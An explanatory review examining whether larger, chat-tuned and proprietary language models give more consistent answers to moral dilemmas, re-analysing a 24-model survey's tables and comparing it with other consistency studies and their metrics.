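# Do larger and chat-tuned language models give more consistent ethical answers?

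## What consistency, scale and chat tuning mean here

Large language models are computer programs that learn from a great deal of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them, and people ask these chatbots moral questions. A model is ethically consistent to the degree that it gives the same answer to a moral question when the question is reworded, reordered or told differently. In *Can We Trust Them?*, Delaflor, Delgado Solorzano and Toxtli (2025) surveyed 24 models and reported that larger models, chat-tuned models and proprietary models change their answers less often.

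A language model can change its ethical verdict when a dilemma is reworded. On the Reddit forum *Am I the Asshole?* (AITA), people describe a quarrel and strangers judge who was in the wrong. One poster asked, "AITA for saying spousal love is conditional?" In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested how steady models' verdicts on such posts are. They had a language model rewrite this post without the forum's slang, so the question became "Am I at fault for saying spousal love is conditional?" At least three of the four models tested changed their verdict, although the quarrel was the same.

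A person who asks a model for ethical guidance sees only the answer to their own wording, and can't tell whether another phrasing would have brought a different one. Elkins and Chun (2026) point out in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* that two users with identical facts may get opposite guidance, each delivered confidently. In *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic classified roughly 6% of about 639,000 conversations as requests for personal guidance, though most of these concerned health, careers, relationships and money.

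Whether the advice influences people is less settled, and the evidence that it does is stronger for stated judgments than for decisions with money at stake. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, showed people a dilemma about killing one person to save five, together with an answer from ChatGPT. People's judgments shifted towards the answer they had read, yet 80% said they would have judged the same without it. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, found an influence similar to that of expert advice, though not on every decision. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity, and neither AI nor human advice changed what they did.

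Two weeks after ChatGPT's release in 2022, Krügel and colleagues asked it "Would it be right to sacrifice one person to save five others?" and several variants, each in a new conversation. They got arguments both for and against the sacrifice. This inconsistency is usually attributed to the differences in wording, but it could equally be due to chance, because a model can answer the identical prompt differently on two occasions.

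### From probabilities to an answer

A model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula converts the scores into probabilities. When the prompt ends by asking for option A or option B, most of the probability should sit on those two letters. The software then draws a token at random according to the probabilities, a step known as sampling. A setting called temperature, $T$, controls how strongly the draw favours the likelier tokens. With $z_i$ as the logit of token $i$,

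$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose a model answers A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time at a temperature of 1. At 0.7, a common setting in studies of moral consistency, A's share rises to 64%. At 0.1 it reaches 98%, and it approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero, though the model's underlying preference for A is as slight as before. A low temperature therefore makes the model repeat its answer more often, but it can also exaggerate the effect of rewording a question. If an edit moves the split at a temperature of 1 from 52–48 to 48–52, the change is hardly noticeable there, but near zero it switches the model's answer from A to B.

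*Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) derived this dependence from the logits of several OpenAI models and found that it agreed well with repeated samples. Real services do not follow the formula exactly. In a simulated insider-trading case, *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) found that the rate of violations varied by 3 to 10 percentage points between repeated runs at the same temperature. Lowering the temperature did not remove this variation, so setting it to zero does not replace repeated runs. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* did not set the temperature at all and used the chat websites with the providers' default settings.

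### Size, tuning and access

"Scale" here means how many parameters, or weights, a model has. These are the numbers that training adjusts and that, according to CFG's *Beyond the binary*, define the model's behaviour. Meta's Llama 3, for example, came in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Companies that keep their weights private often keep the count private too. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) leaves the size of OpenAI's GPT-4o blank in its list of models, and Delaflor and colleagues label GPT-4o large and GPT-4o-mini small without giving a figure for either.

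A base model has been trained only to predict text. When given a dilemma, it continues the text, which may produce an answer, a second dilemma or a forum reply. Developers make a chat-tuned model by training a base model further to follow instructions and reply as an assistant. This post-training usually starts with example conversations. Then people or other models compare candidate replies, and the training makes the preferred kind more likely. Anthropic describes one round of post-training aimed at reducing excessive agreement with users in relationship advice. The company wrote artificial scenarios, had Claude produce two replies to each, and had a separate copy of Claude grade how well the replies followed the company's written principles. Such a procedure rewards giving the same answer to two wordings of a question only if the grading includes that criterion. Tuning might make a model's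 answers more consistent or give it new habits that depend on phrasing, and finding out which requires measurement.

Models also differ in how researchers can access them. The OECD's *Balancing innovation transparency and risk in open weight models* defines an open-weight model as one that anyone can download and run locally. A proprietary model is available only through its owner's service. A researcher who has the weights can read the model's probabilities directly, and can test the base version if the developer has released it. A service may return only text, and the owner can change the system behind it. For this reason, Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, counts the model version, request settings and date as part of what is measured.

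### Steady, agreeable or right

A model that says "yes" to every question is perfectly repeatable, since it gives the same answer each time a prompt is run. It also passes a simple test of rewording, because it still says "yes" when a few words are replaced with synonyms. Huang argues that a model with a settled judgment would give opposite answers when asked whether it approves of a course of action and, in a fresh conversation, whether it opposes it. This model says "yes" to both and so contradicts itself. Repeating an answer and holding a position under rewording are different properties, and how different they look depends on which rewordings the tester tries.

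Consistency is also different from agreement with human judgment. A model might match the majority of survey respondents on average while changing its answers to half the questions, or it might consistently give an answer that few people share. In *SaGE*, Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues (2024) built an early measure of moral consistency and concluded that task accuracy and consistency are independent problems.

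A model can be consistent without judging well. One that always recommended the cruel option would score perfectly on consistency. People's approval doesn't establish good judgment either. In an interview with Dolan (2025), *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, Maximilian Maier, a psychologist who studies biases in the moral advice of language models, said that users may rate a chatbot's advice above an expert's even when it is no sounder. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) give a similar warning about models that pass tests for bias in the title of their article, *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*. In some uses, consistency is even a defect. Moore and colleagues mention filling a simulated social network, where one model has to stand in for many people who disagree.

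Still, consistency is worth measuring, because users can't learn much about a quarrel from a model's verdict if it depends on whether they typed "AITA" or "Am I at fault".

### How to count a change

The flip rate is the share of cases in which a model's choice changes after a perturbation, that is, a controlled edit to the dilemma or its instructions. For $N$ dilemmas with original answers $y_i$ and answers $y'_i$ after the edit,

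$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[y'_i \neq y_i]$$

where the bracketed term is 1 for a change and 0 otherwise. If 12 answers out of 50 change, the flip rate is 24%.

Some of those 12 answers might have changed even without the edit. To find the noise floor, the researcher runs the identical prompt again and counts how many answers differ. If 4 of the 50 do, the noise floor is 8%, and the edit accounts for roughly 16 of the 24 percentage points.

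Subtraction is only a rough correction. If a model picks option $k$ with probability $p_k$ before the edit and $q_k$ after it, two runs of the original prompt differ with probability $1-\sum_k p_k^2$, and an original run differs from an edited one with probability $1-\sum_k p_k q_k$. For a model that moves from 80–20 to 60–40, these probabilities are 32% and 44%. For a model that starts at 50–50, both are 50% even if the edit makes the model completely certain, so comparing single answers cannot detect any effect.

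The noise floor also depends on the number of runs. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva run the original prompt three times, take the most common verdict as the model's answer, and calculate the noise floor from the dilemmas that don't get the same verdict all three times. If a model splits 80–20 between two verdicts on a dilemma, three runs will fail to match 48% of the time, compared with 32% for two runs. Comparing noise floors from different papers therefore requires checking how each was counted.

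Normalised entropy measures how widely a model's answers spread when it gets the same prompt many times. With $K$ possible answers and $s_j$ as the share of runs that gave answer $j$,

$$H = \frac{s_1\log(1/s_1) + \dots + s_K\log(1/s_K)}{\log K}$$

Normalised entropy is 0 if every run gives the same answer and 1 if the runs divide evenly among all the options. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva use fifteen runs and five possible verdicts, from "self at fault" to "no verdict". If twelve runs give one verdict and three give another, the normalised entropy is 0.31. With only two options, the same split would score 0.72, so two values can be compared only if they are based on the same set of options.

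The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares whole distributions, $P$ before the edit and $Q$ after it, through their average $M=\frac{1}{2}(P+Q)$:

$$D_{JS}(P\|Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k P_k\log_2\frac{P_k}{M_k} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k Q_k\log_2\frac{Q_k}{M_k}$$

With base-2 logarithms, the Jensen–Shannon divergence runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. It can give a very different result from the flip rate. If a model's split between two options moves from 55–45 to 45–55, its preferred option changes, but the divergence is only 0.007. If the split moves from 95–5 to 55–45, the preferred option stays the same, but the divergence is 0.17. Which change is less consistent depends on whether one cares about the model's verdict or its confidence in that verdict.

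Moore and colleagues use the probabilities a model assigns to the option letters. They extend the measure to more than two wordings by averaging each distribution's distance from a central distribution. On their scale, a complete reversal between two options scores about 0.46, so a score of 0.4 is close to a complete reversal.

### Changes that should matter and changes that should not

All these measures count changes. None of them can tell whether the change was a mistake.

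Some edits plainly should not change a moral verdict, such as swapping a word for a synonym or printing option B above option A. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* distinguishes position bias, a tendency to favor an option because of its place in the list, from selection bias, a tendency to favor a label such as "A". Reversing the question is a harder test, since the answer should reverse too. The frame-consistent rate applies a similar idea to outcomes that a person can reach by acting or by not acting. Even in these tests, the cause of a failure can be unclear. Huang observes that in a yes/no question, the verdict coincides with the word "yes" and its position on the page, so any of the three may have affected the answer.

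Other edits add information that a careful adviser should weigh. Delaflor and colleagues use four kinds of perturbation, and only one, rewording sentences, is meant to leave the situation unchanged. The others change the setting (an environmental project now takes place "during a period of increasing storm events"), add stakeholders (a business has consulted fair-trade and consumer groups) or stress a value such as privacy. A model that changed its recommendation because of the storms might be reasoning well.

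Van Nuenen and Sachdeva draw this line between dilemma-preserving and dilemma-augmenting edits. Adding a remark that the weather was unusually warm preserves the dilemma. Having the narrator admit "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" augments it, because a pattern of behaviour is evidence about blame. They concede that retelling a story in the third person, which they class as preserving, can subtly change who seems to have acted and with what intention. Elkins and Chun note that somebody who thinks an act permissible but not required can coherently reject both "they should do it" and "they should not do it", even though the two look like exact opposites.

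Ethical robustness requires a model to keep its judgment when irrelevant features change and to revise it when relevant ones do. A model with a flip rate of zero on every edit in every study would fail the second requirement.

### Three comparisons that overlap

The claim that larger, chat-tuned and proprietary models are more consistent combines three comparisons: large against small, chat-tuned against base, and proprietary against open-weight. In the models people test, these traits occur together. All six proprietary models in the survey by Delaflor and colleagues were chat-tuned, while half of the twelve models in its main open-weight group were base models. Part of the gap between the two groups' averages may therefore come from tuning rather than from whether the models are proprietary. Elkins and Chun give a similar warning about their own sample, in which every model in the open-source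 group had between 1 and 4 billion parameters. The smallest models also ran locally in quantised form, with their weights rounded to save memory, so openness, size, hosting and rounding all changed at once.

To separate the effects of scale and chat tuning, a study can vary one and hold everything else constant. It can test scale by comparing two sizes of model from one family with the same kind of tuning, and test tuning by comparing a base model with its chat-tuned version, such as the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 pair that Moore and colleagues use. Proprietary systems seldom allow either comparison. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) acknowledges that outsiders cannot experimentally separate the effects of original training from those of post-training in commercial systems.

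A matched pair would hardly help with the third comparison, between open and proprietary models, because releasing a model's weights does not change its answers. If proprietary models really are more consistent, the cause must be something that tends to come with being proprietary, such as size, tuning, training data or the way the company serves the model.

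## The 24-model survey behind the claim

Delaflor and colleagues gave 24 models 70 short vignettes, each posing a dilemma with two options. The dilemmas came from medical, professional, research, environmental, business and technology ethics, and dealt with problems such as rationing treatment and protecting personal data. Each vignette had an original version and four edited ones, and each model answered every version three times at a temperature of 0.7, for a total of 25,200 queries.

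Each prompt began with "Respond your choice with no explanation:", and replies were limited to 30 tokens, so the models had almost no room to reason before choosing. Gemini 1.5 Pro, itself one of the 24 models, then coded each reply as 1 for the first option, 2 for the second or 0 for a refusal. People checked a random sample of the codes, but the article gives no error rate. A miscoded reply can make a model look inconsistent. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), a study of how models answer survey questions put to Europeans, reports that its sorting rules were right for 97.6% of 127 replies that people had labelled by hand.

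One of the four kinds of edit only rewords the vignette. In the article's example, a medical team that "must decide how to allocate the limited resources" becomes a team that "needs to determine the criteria for allocating" scarce resources. The other three kinds change the setting, add stakeholders or stress a value.

Delaflor and colleagues concluded that larger models "consistently outperformed smaller ones", that chat-tuned versions did better than base versions, and that proprietary models were more consistent than open ones. They added that even the large proprietary models remained vulnerable to changes in context.

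### Text against tables

The article reports results for each model in three tables and averages for groups of models in the text. Many of these averages cannot be reproduced from the tables.

The clearest mismatch between the text and the tables is the figure 34.75%, which the text gives as the average change rate of five different groups. The table rows average 27.6% for open models, 27.0% for "uncensored" models, 21.5% for the Llama 3.1 family, 40.8% for base models and 26.0% for small models. The text also gives 29.41% for large models, but in the tables that is the rate of a single small model from Mistral, and the rows for large models average 21.2%.

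Some of the figures in the text cannot all be true, whatever the tables contain. The survey has twelve small and twelve large models, so the overall average must be halfway between the averages for the two sizes, 34.75% and 29.41%. That is about 32.1%, but the text gives 23.61%. It also says that base models answered an average of 47.33 of 70 questions and completed 77.38% of them, but 47.33 out of 70 is 67.6%. The text lists change rates for five of the six domains, from 28.57% for business ethics to 100% for professional ethics, but gives an average across domains of 23.52%, which is lower than any of the five. Even if no answers had changed in technology ethics, the missing domain, the average for all six would be about 50%.

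The description of the design is inconsistent too. The introduction mentions five types of perturbation, while the method section describes four. The number of queries fits four edited versions plus the original. Six domains with "ten examples per category" would make 60 vignettes, not 70.

The reference list contains at least two wrong identifiers. The preprint number given for "Scaling laws for ethical reasoning in large language models" belongs to *Distributionally Robust Receive Combining* (Wang, Dai and Li, 2024), a paper about estimating wireless signals. The number given for an article on the consistency of language models in ethical reasoning leads to work on recognising emotions in faces. These may be clerical errors, but readers can't use these numbers to find the earlier evidence on scale.

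The tables look much more reliable than the group averages in the text, so it makes sense to work from the table rows instead. Every change rate in the tables converts to a whole number of vignettes (GPT-4o-mini's 7.14% is 5 of 70, and the small Gemini model's 11.94% is 8 of 67), and the average over all 24 rows matches the overall rate of 23.61% given in the text.

The text also reports p-values below 0.01 for the differences between sizes and between base and chat-tuned models. These do not support the group averages, because the analysis as described does not test consistency. Delaflor and colleagues converted the models' choices to a binary variable and tested whether its mean differed between groups. If one model picked the first option in 60% of vignettes and another picked it in 40%, this test would find a highly significant difference with enough queries, even if neither model ever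 changed an answer.

### Rates for each model

The rates below are rounded from the published tables, and the counts are worked out from the percentages. The averages, pair counts and confidence intervals were calculated from those tables and do not appear in the article. Each average weights all models equally.

| Family | Group | Smaller model: answers changed | Larger model: answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
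| Gemini 1.5 | Proprietary, chat-tuned | 11.9% (8 of 67) | 4.5% (3 of 67) |
| GPT-4o | Proprietary, chat-tuned | 7.1% (5 of 70) | 11.4% (8 of 70) |
| Mistral | Proprietary, chat-tuned | 29.4% (20 of 68) | 9.2% (6 of 65) |
| DeepSeek | Open, chat-tuned | 31.0% (13 of 42) | 13.6% (9 of 66) |
| Llama 3.1 | Open, chat-tuned | 15.2% (10 of 66) | 3.1% (2 of 64) |
| Qwen2 | Open, chat-tuned | 16.4% (11 of 67) | 7.5% (5 of 67) |
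| DeepSeek | Open, base | 36.8% (7 of 19) | 60.9% (28 of 46) |
| Llama 3.1 | Open, base | 32.1% (18 of 56) | 35.6% (16 of 45) |
| Qwen2 | Open, base | 46.3% (25 of 54) | 32.8% (21 of 64) |
| Llama 2 | "Uncensored", chat-tuned | 32.3% (21 of 65) | 52.7% (29 of 55) |
| Llama 3 | "Uncensored", chat-tuned | 36.8% (25 of 68) | 8.6% (6 of 70) |
| WizardLM | "Uncensored", chat-tuned | 16.7% (6 of 36) | 14.8% (8 of 54) |

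The second number in each bracket is how many original vignettes the model answered, so it is below 70 when the model refused some. "Uncensored" usually means an open-weight model that someone has tuned further on examples without refusals. Delaflor and colleagues do not say which versions they used.

Chat tuning has the clearest result. DeepSeek, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 each appear in two sizes, with a base and a chat-tuned version of each size, giving six matched pairs. In all six, the chat-tuned version changed a smaller share of its answers, and the average share fell from 40.8% to 14.5%. For the large Llama 3.1 model, it fell from 16 of 45 to 2 of 64. In all three families, even the small chat-tuned model was more consistent than the large base model.

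The cause of the drop is less clear. The article's text calls it an effect of "instruction style", which suggests that each model received two kinds of prompt, but the method section describes two versions of each model. The prompt was an instruction, and only the chat-tuned versions were trained to follow instructions. Some of the 26-point difference may therefore reflect how reliably a model produces a usable answer at all. Moore and colleagues also compare base and chat-tuned versions, but they largely avoid this problem by reading the probabilities that the models assign to the option letters.

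### The gap between proprietary and open models

The six proprietary models average 12.3% and the twelve in the main open group average 27.6%, a gap of about 15 percentage points. But every proprietary model is chat-tuned, while half of the open ones are base models. The six open chat-tuned models average 14.5%, about 2 points above the proprietary average. Most of the apparent advantage of proprietary models in this comparison therefore comes from the base models in the open group.

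The size of the remaining gap depends on how one classifies a few models. The uncensored models also have open weights, and adding them to the open chat-tuned group raises its average to 20.7%. But that combined group includes the oldest models in the survey and versions that outsiders may have altered. Delaflor and colleagues also count Mistral Nemo, the small Mistral model, as proprietary. Mistral AI's *Mistral NeMo* (2024) announced it as a 12-billion-parameter model, with downloadable weights for both the base and instruction-tuned versions under the Apache 2.0 licence. Mistral Nemo has by far the highest change rate in the proprietary group, so correcting its label makes the proprietary models look better. Moving it to the main open chat-tuned group gives averages of 8.8% for proprietary models and 16.6% for open ones.

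Relabelling one model can change the gap from 2 points to 8, so the groups are too small to establish how large the gap is. The large chat-tuned Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, has the lowest rate in the survey.

### Larger against smaller

The larger model had the lower change rate in eight of the twelve pairs. If each pair were decided by a fair coin toss, the larger model would come out ahead at least that often about 19% of the time, so the count alone is weak evidence, and "consistently outperformed" overstates it.

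The difference between small and large models also varies with tuning. Among chat-tuned models, the larger one did better in seven of nine pairs, and the average falls from 21.9% for small models to 13.9% for large ones. Among base models, the larger one did better in one of three pairs, and the average rises from 38.4% to 43.1%. There is no evidence in the survey that size makes answers more consistent before post-training, though three pairs are very few.

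The two chat-tuned exceptions are Llama 2 and GPT-4o. The larger Llama 2 model's rate was 20 points higher, but the article does not identify the uncensored versions, so the two sizes may have had different tuning. The GPT-4o reversal is more interesting because both models answered all 70 vignettes. GPT-4o-mini changed its answer on 5 and GPT-4o on 8.

How much weight can a difference of three vignettes bear? The usual confidence interval for a percentage relies on the central limit theorem, a result about averages of large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated small evaluations and found that such intervals were too narrow. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which for an observed share $\hat p$ of $n$ vignettes is

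$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. For GPT-4o-mini this gives 3.1% to 15.7%, and for GPT-4o 5.9% to 21.0%. The intervals overlap heavily.

Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, and a paired comparison would be more sensitive because both models saw the same vignettes. The tables don't give the answers to each vignette, which that comparison needs, but they are enough to work out the strongest possible evidence of a difference. It would arise if the five vignettes on which GPT-4o-mini changed its answer were all among the eight on which GPT-4o did. The models would then differ on three vignettes, all in the same direction, and three coin tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time. So the GPT-4o pair is no evidence that the larger model is less consistent, or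 that it is more consistent.

For comparison, the interval for the large Llama 3.1 base model is 23.2% to 50.2%, and the interval for its chat-tuned version is 0.9% to 10.7%, so the two do not overlap. All of these intervals are calculated as if the vignettes were independent. Bowyer and colleagues show that such intervals can be too narrow when questions come in related clusters, and vignettes from the same domain may be related in this way.

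"Large" and "small" are also loose terms for some of these pairs. *Mini but Mighty*, a news report on GPT-4o-mini's release, notes that OpenAI disclosed nothing about the model's architecture or training, and said only that it was roughly the size of models such as the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The two GPT-4o models compared here may differ in much besides size.

### Refusals

Each model's change rate covers only the vignettes whose original version it answered. The small DeepSeek base model answered 19 of 70, so its rate of 36.8% means seven changed answers out of 19, with an interval from 19% to 59%. Its chat-tuned version answered 42, so the two rates are based on partly different vignettes.

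The change rate can make a model look more consistent than it is, because it leaves out refusals that turn into answers, which a user would notice. The small WizardLM model changed 6 of its 36 answers, or 16.7%, which looks respectable for an open model. But it had refused the other 34 vignettes, and it answered 32 of those after an edit. The tables record the share of refusals that turned into answers in a separate column, "% Promote". The article's text interprets the same figure as showing that the responses "were deemed valuable", which is a different claim. No column records answers that turned into refusals, and the article does not explain whether those count as changes.

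Many of the survey's "refusals", coded as zero, may not have been refusals. Base models have had no post-training to teach them to decline a question, yet they have the most zeros, about 23 of 70 on average. The uncensored models average 12 and the proprietary ones 2, though one would expect uncensored models to refuse less. With only three codes available, a reply that ran past the 30-token limit or continued the story probably ended up as a zero. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) put more than 600 trolley problems to models in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* and found that a missing answer was more often a failure to follow the requested format than a refusal. Huang similarly found that 118 of 121 Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite replies flagged as refusals engaged with the question but declined to put a moral judgement on a numeric scale.

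Missing answers depend on the prompt, which makes them more harmful than if they were random. In *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025), Llama 2 gave a valid answer to 93% of trolley problems with no assigned persona, but to 11% with a male persona. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) found that abstention rates varied with the experimental condition. Refusals can also depend on the model's settings. Huang asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 two questions about veterinary ethics under several configurations. It refused none of 480 times with a manual budget for extended thinking, but 471 to 479 times in two other configurations.

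Researchers deal with missing answers in several ways. Samway and colleagues repeat the query up to ten times until the model gives a usable reply. This fills the gaps, but if a model rarely answers, the reply they record may be its least typical one. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023) describes adding an instruction that tells models not to say that a language model cannot answer moral questions. That usually worked, but it changed the prompt. Huang flags refusals and never scores them as judgements. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* restricts comparisons to questions that every model answered. In the survey by Delaflor and colleagues, that restriction would leave at most 19 vignettes.

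Another correction the tables allow is to count each refusal that became an answer as a change and divide by all 70 vignettes. The average rates of change are then 14.0% for proprietary models, 22.1% for open chat-tuned models and 55.2% for open base models. Chat tuning still lowers the rate in all six pairs, and the larger model still has the lower rate in eight of twelve, so refusals do not account for either pattern. They have more effect on the comparison between proprietary and open chat-tuned models, where the gap widens from 2 points to 8. This is mainly because of the small DeepSeek chat model, which has 38 changes in 70 vignettes by this count. Without it, the open chat-tuned average would be 15.7%.

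### Noise and the rule for counting

Each model answered each vignette fifteen times, three times in its original form and twelve times across four edited versions. The tables reduce these answers to a single result, changed or unchanged, but the article does not give the rule for doing so. If a vignette counts as changed whenever any one of the four edits alters the answer, a model with only a 5% chance of answering differently on each edit would show changes on 18.5% of vignettes. A rule based on the majority of the twelve answers would give a much lower figure. Models within the survey can still be compared if the same rule was used for all of them, but their results can't be compared with flip rates from other studies.

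The article also doesn't report a noise floor (how often a model's answer changes when the vignette is unedited), although its three runs of each original vignette would have been enough to estimate one. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured change rates of 4–13% for unedited dilemmas, using other models and a lower temperature. Eight of the 24 models have change rates below 13%, so the edits may have contributed little to their changes.

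At the other end, the large DeepSeek base model changed 28 of 46 answers, with an interval from 46% to 74%. Answers chosen by coin flip would differ half the time in a comparison of two single answers, and more often if a change under any of four edits counted. The model may therefore never have had an ethical position on these vignettes for the edits to overturn. The same doubt applies less strongly to the other base models. It also affects how to read the benefit of chat tuning, because a chat-tuned model may hold up better against rewording or may only answer less randomly. The three repeated runs per prompt could have helped to separate these explanations, but the published tables combine the runs.

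### Edits that could justify a new answer

Three of the four edits, such as the one that adds frequent storms to an environmental decision, could justify a changed answer. Even the example of pure rewording slightly changes the meaning, since a team that "must decide how to allocate" resources has a different task from one that must set the criteria for allocating them.

People respond to such changes too. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) took dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule, such as killing a gang leader to free hostages, and edited them in three ways without changing the core outcome or the available actions. One edit spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, another described the victims' suffering vividly, and a third replaced strangers with people close to the reader, such as "your family". They then surveyed 132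 people on 20 of the scenarios, showing each person only one version of a scenario. Support for breaking the rule rose by about 8 percentage points when the benefits were spelled out, 11 when the suffering was described, and 12 when the people were close to the reader. All three increases were statistically significant.

People are not necessarily right to change their answers after such edits, and some philosophers would say that a hostage's life matters equally whoever is related to them. Still, a model that never changed its answers would differ from ordinary moral judgement. In the survey by Delaflor and colleagues, the large chat-tuned Llama 3.1 changed 2 of 64 answers, which could reflect steadiness or a failure to account for the storms.

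The tables pool all four edits. Separate rates would help, because a high rate on rewording is much harder to excuse than a high rate on new circumstances. In a stricter design, people would also decide in advance which edits should change the answer, and in which direction, so that a justified revision could count in a model's favour.

### The proposed explanation and the age of the models

Delaflor and colleagues attribute their findings to what they call "survival-relevant pattern recognition". They propose that moral intuitions about cooperation, fairness and harm developed because they helped groups of people survive, and that language models pick up the same patterns from human writing without understanding them. The study doesn't test this explanation. Its design doesn't vary how relevant a dilemma is to survival, and the researchers make no prediction that would distinguish their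 explanation from the simpler one that models imitate the moral language in their training text. They could have tested it by matching dilemmas for length and difficulty, varying the threat to survival or group cohesion, and checking whether answers became more consistent as the threat grew.

The models date from 2023, such as Llama 2 and WizardLM, and 2024, such as GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2. Mistral AI's *Mistral Nemo 12B* (2024) page now lists that model as deprecated from May 2026. Many later models work through a dilemma at length before answering. None of the 24 had the chance to, so the survey can't show whether the same differences between sizes persist when models reason this way.

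## Other surveys across many models, and the gap between proprietary and open ones

Other research groups have compared many models on moral questions. Some measured how stable a model's answers are, and others measured how closely its choices match those of people. Only the stability studies bear directly on the claim by Delaflor and colleagues, but the comparisons with people give the clearest results about model size.

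### Stability when the question changes form

In May and June 2023, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues questioned 28 models about 1,367 moral scenarios for *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*. Sixteen of the models were proprietary and twelve open, and all had some fine-tuning for instructions or dialogue. In 687 of the scenarios, one action is clearly better, such as stopping for a pedestrian. In the other 680, both actions have a serious drawback, such as helping a terminally ill mother to die or refusing to.

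Each scenario came in six forms, made from three question templates with the two actions listed in both orders. The templates asked the model to choose between A and B, to repeat the action it preferred, or to say yes or no to whether it preferred one action to the other. The consistency score for a scenario is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence among the model's answer distributions for the six forms. With base-2 logarithms, a model that always chose one action in three forms and the other action in the remaining three would score 0. A model that chose at random with equal probability would score 1, because its split would be 50–50 under every form, although it would look very inconsistent if measured by flip rate. Scherrer and colleagues therefore plotted consistency against a separate measure of certainty.

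Most of the models gave answers with high certainty, but many of those models were inconsistent. OpenAI's three smallest models, with an estimated 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters, gave confident answers that changed with the template and the order of the options. The smallest open models, from Google and the BigScience project, were consistent but had low certainty even when one action was clearly better. Among small models, the open ones had better consistency scores, though some of that consistency may just reflect their low certainty.

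The large proprietary models GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and two versions of Claude did better, giving answers that were both certain and consistent in the ambiguous scenarios. Their choices correlated with each other at 0.75 or higher, but at no more than 0.28 with those of any model in a second group. That group contained all the open models in the analysis and two proprietary models from AI21, so the split was not simply between open and proprietary models. Scherrer and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences led the models in the first group to make similar choices.

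Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Bias Impact on Symmetric Moral Consistency of Large Language Models*, tested twelve models, ten of them open, on the same scenarios. They wanted to know whether answers change with the order of the options because of a model's moral views or because of a habit of choosing a particular line or letter. The usual test swaps the texts of options A and B. They added one test that swaps only the letters and another that swaps the whole lines, including the letters. A model with no moral view can pass either of the added tests.

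| What changes places | A model that always picks the top line | A model that always picks "B" |
|---|---|---|
| The texts | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |
| The letters | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| The whole lines | Inconsistent | Consistent |

In ambiguous scenarios, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters kept its choice 90.6% of the time when whole lines changed places, the highest score of the twelve models on that test. When only the letters changed places, it kept its choice 11.8% of the time because it was mostly choosing a letter, so the first score alone would be misleading.

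To combine the tests, Zhou and colleagues average the three scores after adjusting each for bias:

$$C_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{1}{3}\sum_{s}\tau_s\,(1-\alpha D_s)$$

Here $\tau_s$ is the share of choices the model kept on test $s$, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. $D_s$ combines two estimates of bias. $D_{pos}$ estimates position bias by measuring how far the letter-exchange score, which that bias inflates, lies from the other two scores. $D_{sel}$ estimates selection bias in the same way, using the whole-line score. $D_s$ is $D_{pos}+D_{sel}$ when the texts change places, $D_{sel}-D_{pos}$ when the letters do, and $D_{pos}-D_{sel}$ when whole lines do.

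The signs in this formula look reversed. Position bias raises the letter-exchange score, so a correction should lower it, but the printed formula raises it further. The error, if it is one, has little effect because the adjustment is small. Plain averages of the published scores are 85.2% in clear scenarios and 61.7% in ambiguous ones, and Zhou and colleagues report corrected averages of 84.8% and 60.7%.

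On the usual test in clear scenarios, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 scores higher than the 7-billion version, at 88.2% to 75.4%. The corrected score puts the smaller model ahead, but so does a plain average of the three tests, at 85.0% to 76.8%. The reversal therefore comes almost entirely from using three tests instead of one. In Llama 3 the larger model has the higher average, and across all twelve models Zhou and colleagues found little correlation between size and consistency.

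The results also don't separate proprietary from open models. In ambiguous scenarios, the proprietary Gemini 1.0 Pro averages 87.7% over the three tests and the open Mixtral 87.3%. GPT-3.5-turbo, the other proprietary model, comes sixth at 55.1%. The two groups' scores are not perfectly comparable, because the researchers read the probabilities of the letters directly from the open models but had to rely on written replies from the proprietary ones. The prompt also mattered a great deal. Adding a few worked examples raised GPT-3.5-turbo's average in ambiguous scenarios from 53.9% to 78.9%, which is more than the gap between many pairs of models.

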